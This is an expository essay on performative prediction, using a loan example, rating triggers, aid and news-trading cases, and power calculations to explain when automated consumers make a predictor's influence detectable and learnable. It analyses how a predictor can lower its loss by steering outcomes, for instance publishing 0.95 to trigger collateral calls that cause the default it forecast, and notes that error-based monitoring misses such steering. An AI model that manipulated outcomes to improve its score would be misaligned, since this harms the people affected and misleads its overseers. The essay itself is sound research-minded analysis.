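# Why fast, deterministic machine consumers make a predictor's influence learnable

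## What would it mean for a predictor to learn its own influence?

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the event it forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the field, opens with the standard example of bank lending. A scoring model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which causes the applicant to default. This forecast is self-fulfilling, but a forecast can also be self-negating. For example, when a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge, the staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

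Standard machine learning fits a model to data on the assumption that the model's output does not affect the source of the data. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that, without this assumption, a predictor can do well either by forecasting outcomes better or by pushing outcomes toward ones that are easier to forecast, which the paper calls steering. A predictor can "learn its own influence" in this sense without having goals or a representation of itself. Training only has to change its parameters until its forecasts steer outcomes in a way that lowers the loss.

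A *predictor* is a trained system that outputs forecasts and is scored on how well they match outcomes. A *consumer* is anyone or anything that reads a forecast and acts on it, and an *automated consumer* is a program that does so without a person deciding. If the program follows a fixed rule, its *trigger* is the forecast value that makes it act. A consumer is *deterministic* if it always acts the same way on the same forecast. The *performative effect* is the causal effect of the forecast on the outcome.

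### An old problem

In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce valid economic forecasts, because any forecast published with enough authority would set off activity that altered the result. The first formal replies came in 1954, from Grunberg and Modigliani on prices, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and from Herbert Simon on election forecasts. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the three showed that a public forecast can come true despite its own effect, provided the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Machine learning took up the problem with *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic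 and colleagues, 2020), which examines when repeated retraining settles on a model that fits the data its own deployment produces. Most recently, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a learner can always efficiently find calibrated forecasts (events forecast at 0.3 happen about 30% of the time), however the forecasts affect the outcomes. But these forecasts may still be very poor, because of the way scores work.

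### How a score rewards steering

The score used here is the Brier loss, the squared gap between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose first that the event has probability q whatever anyone publishes. The expected loss is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, and the second is the event's randomness, which no forecaster can remove. Since only the first term depends on p, the forecaster does best by publishing its true belief, p = q. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*, and the Brier loss is one of many.

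The property holds only while q stays put, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, stress. When the forecast moves the event, q has to give way to a *response function* R(p), the probability of the outcome when the predictor publishes p. The expected loss becomes

(p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p)),

and now both terms depend on p. The randomness of the event has turned into something the forecast can change.

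A forecast p is *self-consistent* if it equals the probability it brings about, so that p = R(p). The error term is then zero, which leaves an expected Brier loss of q(1 − q), where q is the common value. This loss is 0.25 at q = 0.5, 0.09 at 0.1 and 0.9, and zero at 0 and 1. So if a situation allows several self-consistent forecasts, the expected loss is lower for those closer to 0 or 1, even though all of them are honest.

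Oesterheld and colleagues show that under any proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event, not just the Brier loss, the best-scoring self-consistent forecast is either the highest or the lowest one available. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on that forecast. With the response function they choose, the self-consistent forecasts are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. The expected Brier loss is 0.24 for the middle forecast and 0.09 for each of the other two, so a forecast that makes a bank run likely scores as well as one that makes it unlikely.

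Perdomo builds a more extreme case, in which calibrated forecasts can explain nothing about the outcome. The outcome's probability is the forecast plus 0.01 when the forecast is at most one half, and the forecast minus 0.01 when it is above. A predictor that picks at random between one half and slightly more than one half is almost perfectly calibrated, but it has the worst possible squared loss, about 0.25. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would give a loss of only 0.01.

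### A loan, read by software and by people

The rest of the argument uses a small invented example. Each week a predictor publishes the probability that a borrower will miss Friday's payment. Without intervention, that probability is 0.20. The lender runs software that reads the forecast and, if it is 0.30 or more, calls collateral, which means demanding a deposit as security. The deposit empties the account that the payment would have come from, so the risk of a missed payment rises to 0.95. The borrower and lender start afresh each week, unaffected by earlier debts or disputes.

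The response function therefore has two flat pieces. R(p) is 0.20 for every forecast below 0.30 and 0.95 for every forecast from 0.30 up. It isn't continuous, so the 1954 proofs don't cover it, yet it has two self-consistent forecasts all the same. Publish 0.20, the software does nothing, and the risk is 0.20. Publish 0.95, the software calls the collateral, and the risk is 0.95. The expected losses are

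0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

The second is less than a third of the first, so judged by score alone, the predictor does far better by publishing 0.95. Over many weeks its record would look excellent, but the borrower goes from missing one payment in five to missing nineteen in twenty.

Suppose people read the same forecast instead. A loan officer who sees 0.95 may phone the borrower, review the file, or ignore the number because it doesn't fit what she knows. If these responses together raise the risk from 0.20 to 0.23, publishing 0.95 gives an expected loss of (0.95 − 0.23)² + 0.23 × 0.77 ≈ 0.70, more than four times the loss from publishing 0.20.

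A straight line is adequate for the forecasts in between. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses a "drift" model in which the true probability moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the expert's published forecast. A fraction of 0.04 gives exactly the 0.23 above.

| Published forecast | Risk when software reads it | Expected loss | Risk when people read it | Expected loss |
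|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.204 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.216 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.23 | 0.70 |

When software reads the forecast, the loss jumps at the trigger and then falls as the forecast increases, dropping below 0.16 only for forecasts above about 0.61. When people read the forecast, the loss only rises.

Some incentive to steer remains even with human readers. Chan proves that under drift, no strictly proper scoring rule makes the undisturbed probability the best forecast to publish, unless that probability is exactly one half. In the loan example with human readers, the best forecast is about 0.187, slightly below the truth, and publishing it lowers the risk by a twentieth of a percentage point. This reduces the loss by roughly 0.00016, so the incentive would be hard to distinguish from zero. With software,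 the reduction is 0.1125, about 700 times as large.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner help explain the 0.1125 by splitting a newly deployed model's loss into two parts, its loss on the data the old model produced and the change in loss that comes from the new model's effect on the data. Suppose a predictor that has been publishing 0.20 switches to 0.95. On the old weeks, when 20 percent of payments were missed, the new forecast would score 0.7225. The software's reaction lowers that by 0.675, to 0.0475, while human readers' reaction lowers it by only 0.027. A procedure that judges forecasts against outcomes already on file would therefore reject 0.95 in both versions of the loan. The advantage of 0.95 with software shows up only in weeks when the predictor has published it.

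### The argument, and four questions it runs together

The case that automated consumers make a predictor's influence learnable goes like this.

1. A program acting by a fixed rule makes the performative effect larger, more regular and quicker than people do. In the loan the risk moves by 0.75 instead of 0.03, the same forecast gets the same reaction every week, and the result is in by Friday.
2. An effect of that kind shows up in the predictor's training data, where a small, erratic or slow one would drown in other causes.
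3. Training on that data then moves the forecasts to where the effect lowers the loss.

The arithmetic in the loan example supports the first step only because the example assumes that step, and it doesn't establish the second or third. Separating four questions helps show what each step requires.

*Existence* is the question of whether the forecast has a causal effect on the outcome, that is, whether the risk would differ between two weeks that were alike in everything but the published number. The answer depends on how lenders and borrowers behave, whether or not anyone keeps records.

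*Detectability* is whether the data could reveal the effect. Suppose the predictor has published 0.95 every week for two years and the borrower has missed 95 percent of payments. Those records fit the collateral story and a borrower who was never going to pay equally well. Perdomo remarks that an observer of such forecasts might well conclude that the predictor is just very good and isn't influencing anything. Varying the forecasts helps but may not be enough, because a predictor usually computes its forecast from facts about the borrower that also affect the outcome directly. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) uses this causal structure, in which the features affect the outcome both directly and through the prediction.

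*Payoff* is whether using the effect improves the score, which even a large effect may not do. If a payment holiday that cuts the risk to 0.02 replaces the collateral call, and the trigger is 0.60, the predictor can change the outcome greatly but gains nothing by doing so. Publishing 0.60 gives a loss of 0.356, against 0.16 for leaving the borrower alone. With the trigger at 0.30, publishing 0.30 lowers the loss to 0.098, even though that forecast is 0.28 above the resulting risk. The best-scoring forecast therefore need not be honest. Oesterheld and colleagues find that for smooth response functions it almost never is, at least away from 0 and 1. In the original loan example, the honest forecast and the one that steers the outcome happen to coincide at 0.95, because the response is flat on either side of the trigger.

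*Uptake* concerns whether a given training procedure would find the better-scoring forecasts. A predictor fitted once to old records may end up making different forecasts from one that engineers retrain every month on the outcomes of its own published forecasts, even if the borrower, the software and the loss function are the same.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that change the distribution of their own inputs, and its vocabulary fits these questions fairly well. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training experience, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour. The paper's running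 example is a content recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. If some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, an incentive to drive away the harder ones is present. A training algorithm that doesn't account for how recommendations affect who stays will hide this incentive. An outer layer of selection, which trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst scorers with copies of the best, may reveal it again, as happened in some of the paper's experiments.

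In the loan example, existence and payoff together mean that the incentive to publish 0.95 is present. Uptake covers the other two terms, which are whether the training procedure reveals the incentive and whether this particular predictor, with the weeks it has had, pursues it. Detectability has no exact counterpart in the scheme. It concerns what an ideal analyst could learn from the records, and a training procedure may miss what such an analyst would find. In a sense, the reverse can also happen, because a procedure that tries several predictors and keeps the best scorer can end up at 0.95 without estimating any effect, if one candidate publishes high forecasts and the comparison uses the outcomes that followed.

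When a predictor doesn't use its influence, it is hard to tell why, because a learner can fail to pursue an incentive that training has revealed. Krueger and colleagues note that this may happen through limited capacity, too little training or chance. If a loan predictor has published 0.20 every week for a year, its training procedure might hide the incentive, or it might never have published a number above 0.30.

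## How do automated consumers respond to forecasts differently from people?

The loan example assumes that software reacts more strongly than people do. Real consumers vary in four relevant ways. A consumer may follow a fixed rule, so the same forecast always leads to the same action. It may act within seconds or take days. It may act on every forecast that calls for action, whereas a person would ignore some. Many consumers may also share one rule, so their actions add up instead of cancelling out. Most well-documented cases involve contracts and funding plans that commit people to act roughly as a program would.

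### Contracts that act on credit ratings

A credit rating is a coarse forecast of default. Manso (2011), in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, treats each grade as a band of default probabilities and counts a rating as accurate if the borrower's probability of default falls inside the band. Many loan and bond contracts contain a *rating trigger*, a clause that raises the interest rate or requires collateral or earlier repayment when the rating drops to a specified level. In a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's, 87.5 percent of firms reported exposure to such clauses.

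In Manso's model, a firm's credit rating affects the default risk it is meant to predict. The firm's cash flow varies randomly, and its owners choose how low it must fall before they default. A lower rating raises the interest the firm pays, which gives the owners reason to default sooner. The probability of default then rises, so an accurate agency has to lower the rating. A harsh rating policy leads to more expensive debt and more defaults than a lenient one, but the two can both be accurate given the behaviour they produce. In Manso's main numerical example, expected bankruptcy losses are about 10 percent of the firm's assets under the harsh policy and almost nothing under the lenient one.

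Whether a rule linking interest to ratings creates several self-consistent forecasts depends on how the borrower's cash flow behaves as well as on the rule. Only one accurate policy exists if cash flow follows geometric Brownian motion, a standard model in which percentage changes are random and nothing pulls the level back toward an average. The example with two policies uses cash flow that tends to return to a long-run level.

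There is decent evidence that ratings affect borrowing costs as well as reflect them. Manso cites two episodes in which ratings, or the rules investors used to interpret them, changed without any news about the firms. In April 1982 Moody's split its grades more finely, so that a firm rated A became A1, A2 or A3, and bond yields moved in the direction implied by the new label. In 2005 Lehman Brothers changed how its bond indices classified bonds on which the agencies disagreed, and the bonds that moved up to investment grade under the new rule earned unusually high returns. The second episode is especially clear evidence because no agency had changed its opinion of any firm.

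Simply comparing borrowers with and without triggers could misleadingly suggest that triggers are good for borrowers. *Performance-Sensitive Debt* (Manso, Strulovici and Tchistyi, 2010) shows that debt whose interest depends on the borrower's performance leads to earlier default than fixed-rate debt of the same market value. But it also finds that firms choosing such loans are more likely to improve their ratings afterwards.

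In August 2008 the insurer American International Group (AIG) told regulators what a downgrade would mean for one of its units, which sold protection against defaults on other people's debt. The filing is quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008). A cut to A1 by Moody's and A+ by Standard & Poor's (S&P) would let the unit's trading partners demand up to $13.3 billion in extra collateral, and a further step down would let them demand another $1.2 billion. The same cuts would also allow early terminations costing up to $5.4 billion.

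On the afternoon of 15 September 2008, Moody's and S&P cut AIG's rating past both levels. According to AIG's *Form 10-K* for 2008, the unit estimated that it would need more than $20 billion, close to the $19.9 billion total from the August figures. Over about the next 15 days, it had to find about $32 billion. On the night after the downgrades, with no private rescue available, AIG's board approved a loan from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

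AIG attributes part of the $32 billion to changes in market values and other factors rather than to the downgrades. It had already posted a net $5.9 billion in additional collateral during July and August as the securities it protected lost value, and its share price had fallen from $22.76 to $12.14 in the week before the downgrades. The contracts made it predictable that a downgrade would create the right to demand money, but not how markets, lenders or the government would then react.

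Rating agencies have long known about their influence but have found it hard to allow for. In December 2001, days after the energy company Enron collapsed, S&P explained why it usually left triggers out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense." It republished the report in 2004 with a correction saying that ratings could reflect the danger from triggers. Manso also cites Kraft (2010), who found that agencies are reluctant to downgrade borrowers whose contracts contain triggers, so these human forecasters seem to adjust to their own influence.

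But an agency can do that deliberately only if it knows which triggers exist. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Shares Fall Again on Doubts* reports that a $690 million obligation Enron disclosed in November 2001 surprised even the agencies that had been in constant contact with its executives. A trained predictor could in principle learn a clause's effect from results alone, but it would need data on many comparable borrowers, since few firms go through the same trigger twice.

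### Aid that changes the damage and leaves the weather alone

Humanitarian agencies use a similar device they call *anticipatory action*, in which donors and aid organisations agree in advance on a forecast level, a sum of money and a plan for spending it. When a flood or drought forecast passes that level, the money goes out before the disaster peaks. In July 2020, a forecast of severe flooding on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh released about $5.2 million from the United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund. In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021) studied one part of the programme, a payment of about $53 per household, and found that households receiving it were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood.

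The payment triggered by the forecast did not affect the river. A flood model that engineers score against gauge readings therefore has a flat response function here, however promptly and reliably the money follows the forecast. The model has no influence of this kind to learn. Fybish and Susnjak similarly observe that feedback loops are common in product recommendation and medical diagnosis but less common in weather prediction.

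A forecast of damage can trigger aid that reduces the damage, which changes how accurate the forecast turns out to be. Suppose a predictor publishes a 60 percent chance that a household will go a day without food, which would be correct if no aid came. If the forecast triggers a payment that cuts the risk by 36 percent, the true chance falls to about 38 percent and the forecast is scored as too high. In a drought, early aid may prevent hunger but can't bring rain, so it can affect the score of a hunger forecast but not of a rainfall forecast. Before asking how a consumer behaves, one therefore has to check that its action can affect the outcome used to score the predictor.

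### Reactions within seconds

A quick reaction makes an effect easier to attribute, because little else has time to happen. The best measurements of such reactions come from the stock market. RavenPack, which sells machine-readable news, uses software to score every article on the Dow Jones Newswire and sends the scores to subscribers about 300 milliseconds after publication. One score, from 0 to 100, gives the article's relevance to each company it mentions. A company named as the buyer in a takeover gets 100, while a bank that advised on the deal typically gets about 20. Other scores rate the article as good or bad news for the company.

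These scores describe an article, and no later event proves them right or wrong as it would a forecast. They are still useful evidence about how trading programs react to a published number and whether that number moves prices independently of the news behind it.

Important news normally gets a high relevance score, so a price move after a high score could be a response to the news or to the score. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015), in *First to “Read” the News*, separated the two using the vendor's mistakes. RavenPack rescored old articles, back to 2004, with each new version of its software. The study treated the newest version's scores as the best measure of how relevant an article was, and the older versions' scores as a record of what subscribers had received. Some articles were highly relevant by the new measure, but the old software had given them a low score or missed the company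 altogether. The study compared these with equally relevant articles that the old software had scored correctly. If traders were responding only to the news, prices should have reacted in the same way to both groups.

Stock prices reacted faster to the correctly scored articles. For each article, the study measured the share of the two-minute price movement that came in the first five seconds, which is too little time for a person to read the article and trade. That share was 1.3 percentage points higher when subscribers had received the correct score, a difference of about 10 percent of the average share. Over five seconds, prices also moved about 0.45 of a basis point further in the direction of the sentiment score, or 45 cents on $10,000 of stock.

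The two groups might have differed in some hidden way, so the study repeated the comparison on articles from before April 2009, when RavenPack began sending out the scores fast enough to trade on. It found no significant difference between the groups in those earlier articles, which is fairly convincing evidence that the scores themselves had an effect.

The effect is tiny, but machine reading as a whole probably moves prices more than this, because other companies sell similar scores and some traders run their own software. The effect was measurable because the window was short, the vendor made errors, and the sample contained 321,912 article-company pairs.

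By contrast, after a downgrade, Enron had until the following Monday to repay a debt or put up collateral, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron May Be Forced to Settle $690-Million Debt*. That is quick for corporate finance, but in the meantime Enron also cut its reported profits and sought more cash, having already used up its $3 billion credit line. Anyone measuring the downgrade's effect would have to separate it from the effects of these other events.

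### Readers who ignore the forecast

A contract trigger usually leaves a person who can decide against using it, but a fully automated consumer acts without that last step. A lender who expects a demand to bankrupt the borrower, for example, has a good reason to hold back. AIG's filing said that a downgrade would permit its trading partners to demand collateral. They didn't have to, and AIG thought some were unlikely to end their contracts early because they would give up favourable terms. Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron faces Nov. 26 deadline on partnership collateral* (2001) reports that Enron was working with lenders on an amendment or waiver. Nine days later Enron lost its investment-grade rating. *Enron downgraded to junk bond status; bankruptcy a risk* (de Rouffignac, 2001) reports that this triggered the payment of another $3.3 billion.

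People depart from forecasts even when an institution asks them to take the numbers seriously. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied Virginia judges who were given scores for defendants' risk of reoffending. The scores influenced sentences, which became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones. But judges often used their discretion, for example by treating young defendants more leniently than the scores implied, and they seemed to rely on the scores less over time. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examined Kentucky, where the law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could override the default, and they did so more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

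These departures follow patterns. A predictor that has a defendant's age as an input might learn how age changes the judge's response, but if its inputs leave out what the judge is reacting to, the response will look like noise.

Adding a person to the loan example shows how much completeness matters. Suppose a loan officer has to approve each collateral call, and she approves a share c of them in a way that the predictor can't anticipate. After a forecast above the trigger, the risk of a missed payment is

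0.20 + 0.75c.

The human response in the original example raised the risk to 0.23 and corresponds to approving one call in 25. For larger values of c, the best forecast above the trigger is the resulting risk.

| Share of calls approved | Resulting risk | Expected loss when the predictor publishes that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.11 |
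| 100% | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Leaving the borrower alone and publishing 0.20 gives a loss of 0.16. Steering improves on this only if the officer approves more than four calls in five. At 50 percent approval, the forecast has a very large performative effect, nearly tripling the borrower's risk, but the predictor's score gets worse because the payment has become harder to predict. In this example, steering is worthwhile only if the consumer almost always obeys.

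### Many consumers with one rule

The total response of a group of deterministic programs jumps suddenly only if the programs share a rule. Suppose 100 lenders run deterministic software that reads the same forecast. If they all use a trigger of 0.30, raising the forecast from 0.29 to 0.31 sets off 100 collateral calls. If their triggers are spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.90, the same change sets off two or three. The second group's total response changes gradually, much as a crowd of people's might, even though each program follows its own rule perfectly.

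Traders who have never met can easily end up with the same trigger by using a vendor's recommended setting. RavenPack recommended that subscribers use only articles with a relevance score of 90 or more, and von Beschwitz and colleagues found that prices reacted to articles above that level but not to those below it. Part of this difference must be because the high-scoring articles contained more important news. RavenPack also avoided changing the overall definitions of its scores between versions, because customers might have built strategies around them.

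Contracts are less uniform. Borrowers often have ratings from more than one agency, so a contract has to specify what happens when they differ. Manso cites Wiemann (2010), who checked 50 loan contracts and found that 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. In Manso's model, this choice can affect how soon the borrower defaults. Suppose that two agencies are both lenient and the contracts use the lowest rating. If one agency turns harsh, its rating alone raises the borrower's interest and brings default closer, which makes the other agency's lenient rating inaccurate, so only the harsh policy survives. If the contracts use the highest rating, only the lenient policy survives, by the same logic.

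Uniform responses can also make a forecast wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a navigation system that predicts a small side road will be the fastest way home from a concert. Much of the crowd takes the road, and it jams. If the drivers had ignored the app or split between several roads, the prediction might have been correct. Uniformity makes the total effect bigger, but this improves the predictor's score only if the effect pushes the outcome toward the forecast.

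People often respond to the same public forecast in different ways. If 100 loan officers are each equally likely to tighten or relax their terms, and decide independently, the number who tighten will typically differ from the number who relax by only about 10. With 100 copies of one program, the difference is 100, because they all respond the same way.

The effects of election forecasts on turnout partly cancel out. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) ran experiments comparing forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning with the more familiar forecasts of vote share. The win probabilities made people more certain about the result, confused many of them, and reduced participation in a voting game with money at stake. But lower turnout changes who wins only if one side loses more voters than the other. The researchers argue that the leading side is likely to lose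 more, so the effects needn't cancel completely. A forecast's influence on the result is the difference between the two sides' changes in turnout, and each election happens only once.

### Consumers that randomize, learn and compete

Conventional software gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, but automated consumers built on language models are less consistent. A language model normally generates text by drawing each word from a probability distribution, so the same forecast can lead to "sell" on one run and "hold" on the next. Turning off the random draw doesn't always fix this. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with the random draw turned off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the number of requests a server handles together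 can change tiny rounding errors in its calculations. After they rewrote the relevant code, all 1,000 answers matched.

An agent can vary its wording without changing its action. A trading agent, for example, could explain its decision in 80 different ways and sell every time. An agent may also read the forecast alongside news, account records and earlier messages, and change its action when any of these change. In that respect it is more like the loan officer than the loan software.

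The argument can still hold when consumers respond with some randomness. The response function only requires each forecast to lead to some probability of the outcome, and a consumer that acts nine times in ten meets that requirement. Across many independent agents, the randomness also mostly averages out, so their total response can be nearly as regular as that of one deterministic program. If 1,000 agents each act independently with probability 0.9, about 900 will act, and the total will usually be within 20 of that.

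The same averaging applies to people, which is why experiments can measure the effect of election forecasts. In a large population, the advantage of automated consumers depends more on how strongly they respond, and whether they respond in the same direction, than on how consistent each one is. When a single language model controls the outcome, as the lender does in the loan example, its randomness matters more. It would have to act on over 80 percent of the forecasts above the trigger for steering to be worthwhile.

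Consumers also change their rules, which is a more serious problem for the premise. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found that traders relied more on RavenPack's scores in industries where those scores had recently been informative. When the scores' record over the previous six months was one standard deviation better, their effect on five-second returns was 57 to 100 percent larger. The study doesn't show whether the trading programs learned this by themselves or people adjusted them.

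This could work for or against a predictor that influences its outcomes. One that experiments with badly wrong forecasts may lose its readers before it learns much. But one that makes its forecasts come true builds a good record, and consumers who judge by that record will follow it more closely. The news scores can't show which effect would be stronger, because nobody trained them on the price movements they caused.

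Traders can also undo one another's reactions. The old RavenPack software sometimes wrongly gave articles high relevance scores. Prices at first moved almost as they did after important news, but they began to reverse after about 30 seconds, and most of the movement was gone within two minutes. The regression estimate of this reversal is about the right size but not statistically significant, which the study attributes to the small number of such articles. The published version, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020), describes the distortions as small and quickly corrected.

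The 2015 paper attributes the correction to people who had read the article by then. CAIA's *Inaccurate News Analytics*, a commentary on the research, notes that 30 seconds is also long enough for a more accurate program to profit from the mistake. In both accounts, someone makes money by pushing the price back. If a predictor caused a movement like this, a score based on the price after five seconds would capture its full influence, but most of that influence would be gone after two minutes. A collateral call creates no such opportunity for rivals, because nobody would profit by returning the borrower's cash.

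## How much data does it take to detect the influence?

Suppose a coin toss decides each week whether the loan predictor publishes 0.20 or 0.95. After enough weeks, an analyst can compare how often the borrower missed the payment after each forecast. This is a best case, because real predictors compute their forecasts from facts about the borrower, which makes the forecast's own effect harder to isolate.

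Let each group contain n weeks, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of a missed payment in the two groups. The observed share of missed payments in a group varies around its probability with variance p(1 − p)/n, so the difference between the two shares has a standard error of

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

The usual test declares an effect when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5 percent of the time. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short about half the time. For the test to succeed 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives

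n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

In *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) give the same formula and trace the convention of 80 percent power to Cohen, who treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect.

When software reads the forecast, p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.95, and the formula gives 2.9, or about three weeks per group. This is rough, because the formula relies on the normal distribution, which approximates small counts poorly. Even if the borrower missed all three payments after forecasts of 0.95 and none after forecasts of 0.20, chance alone would produce a split that extreme, in either direction, one time in ten, given three missed payments in six weeks. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, needs about eight weeks per group.

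When people read the forecast, p₂ is 0.23 and the formula gives about 2,940 weeks per group, roughly 1,000 times as many. Most of the gap comes from squaring the difference, since 0.75 is 25 times 0.03, and 25² is 625. The rest comes from variance, because outcomes with probability 0.95 vary less than outcomes with probability 0.23.

It takes more data to learn that using the influence lowers the loss than to learn that the influence exists. In any one week, publishing 0.20 gives a loss of 0.04 or 0.64, and publishing 0.95 gives 0.0025 or 0.9025. The average losses differ by 0.1125, but the weekly losses vary much more than that. Putting the means and variances of the losses into the same formula gives about 60 weeks per group when the readers are software. With human readers, the best forecast lowers the loss by only 0.00016, and confirming this from the losses would take about 38 million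 weeks per group. An analyst could confirm it with fewer weeks of data by estimating the response function and calculating the losses from it, but a procedure that only compares scores can't do this.

### Consumers who act only some of the time

If the outcome is a number, such as a price, an erratic consumer can weaken the average effect and add noise. A yes-or-no outcome leaves less room for extra noise, because its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes, and never exceeds 0.25. In the loan example, a loan officer who approves half of the collateral calls at random produces the same pattern of outcomes as one who approves them all when each call does half as much damage, so her unreliability matters mainly because it weakens the average effect.

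If a fraction a of the calls go ahead, the difference to detect is 0.75a. The amount of data needed is roughly proportional to 1/a², because the square of that difference is in the denominator of the sample-size formula.

| Share of calls that go ahead | Risk after a high forecast | Weeks needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.575 | 23 |
| 25% | 0.39 | 89 |
| 10% | 0.275 | 501 |
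| 4% | 0.23 | 2,940 |
| 1% | 0.21 | 45,200 |

This problem is familiar from field experiments, where many people offered a programme don't take it up. David McKenzie, in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, calculates that 50 percent take-up requires four times the sample of full take-up, and 10 percent requires 100 times. The first step in the table is steeper, nearly eightfold, because the outcomes also stop being almost certain. After that, halving the share roughly quadruples the weeks.

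McKenzie also describes an exception, in which the people who take up a programme are the ones it affects most. The average effect then shrinks by less than take-up does. Similarly, if a loan officer approved calls mainly against borrowers whose accounts the deposit would empty, she would dilute the effect less than her approval rate suggests.

In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) tried out a test that deliberately varies predictions. It replaces a classifier's output with arbitrary labels, assigned by region of the input space, and swaps the labels after a fixed number of cases. If predictions are self-fulfilling, cases of a given kind should become more common while their label is correct. Such predictions change which cases turn up, whereas the loan forecast changes how a given case turns out, but the statistical problem is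 similar.

In one set of simulations with 100,000 cases per run, predictions influenced only one of the two classes. The test detected this influence in 96 percent of runs at the greatest strength, 94 percent at a tenth of that strength and 72 percent at a hundredth. At a thousandth, it detected influence in 10 percent of runs, the same as its false-alarm rate. These strengths are simulator settings, and the researchers say it isn't clear how they translate to real systems.

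The test also failed on credit-card data with simulated influence, in which only 0.17 percent of cases belonged to the rarer class. The two-group formula also requires many forecasts when outcomes are rare. Detecting a doubling from 0.17 to 0.34 percent takes about 14,000 forecasts per group.

Engineers who watch only a predictor's error may miss its influence. Gower-Winter and colleagues tried a standard monitoring method that raises an alarm when a model's error rises, and it never detected the effect. Self-fulfilling predictions can reduce the error, so there was no rise to trigger the alarm.

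### What a fast response adds

The formula measures data in resolved forecasts, so speed matters partly because it determines how many have resolved by the time engineers retrain the predictor. With one borrower and human readers, the required 2,940 weeks per group add up to about 113 years. With 6,000 similar borrowers, collecting the same amount of data takes a week. A large number of forecasts can therefore make up for a weak response, and a predictor's influence may be detectable sooner with a very large human readership than with a single automated consumer that acts once a month.

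That calculation assumes the outcomes are independent. If engineers release a new version of the predictor each week and it changes all the forecasts together, a bad week for the economy could look like an effect of the new version. Educational trials have the same difficulty when they assign whole classrooms to a teaching method. Naqvi and colleagues give the standard correction, which multiplies the sample required by

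1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the size of each cluster and ICC is the correlation between outcomes within it. For 1,000 loans a week with a correlation of just 0.01, the factor is about 11, so the 1,000 outcomes are worth about 91 independent ones. Publishing both high and low forecasts in the same week largely avoids this, because a bad week then affects both groups.

A slow response also gives other causes time to affect the outcome. RavenPack's news scores moved stock prices by about 0.45 of a basis point within five seconds. A trading day of six and a half hours contains 4,680 five-second intervals. If price changes are independent from one moment to the next, their variance grows in proportion to time, so detecting the same shift from closing prices would take about 4,700 times as many articles, even if none of the shift had reversed by then. The variance in whether a borrower misses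 a payment can't grow like that, but other events can still weaken the effect, for instance if the borrower has a month to refill the account.

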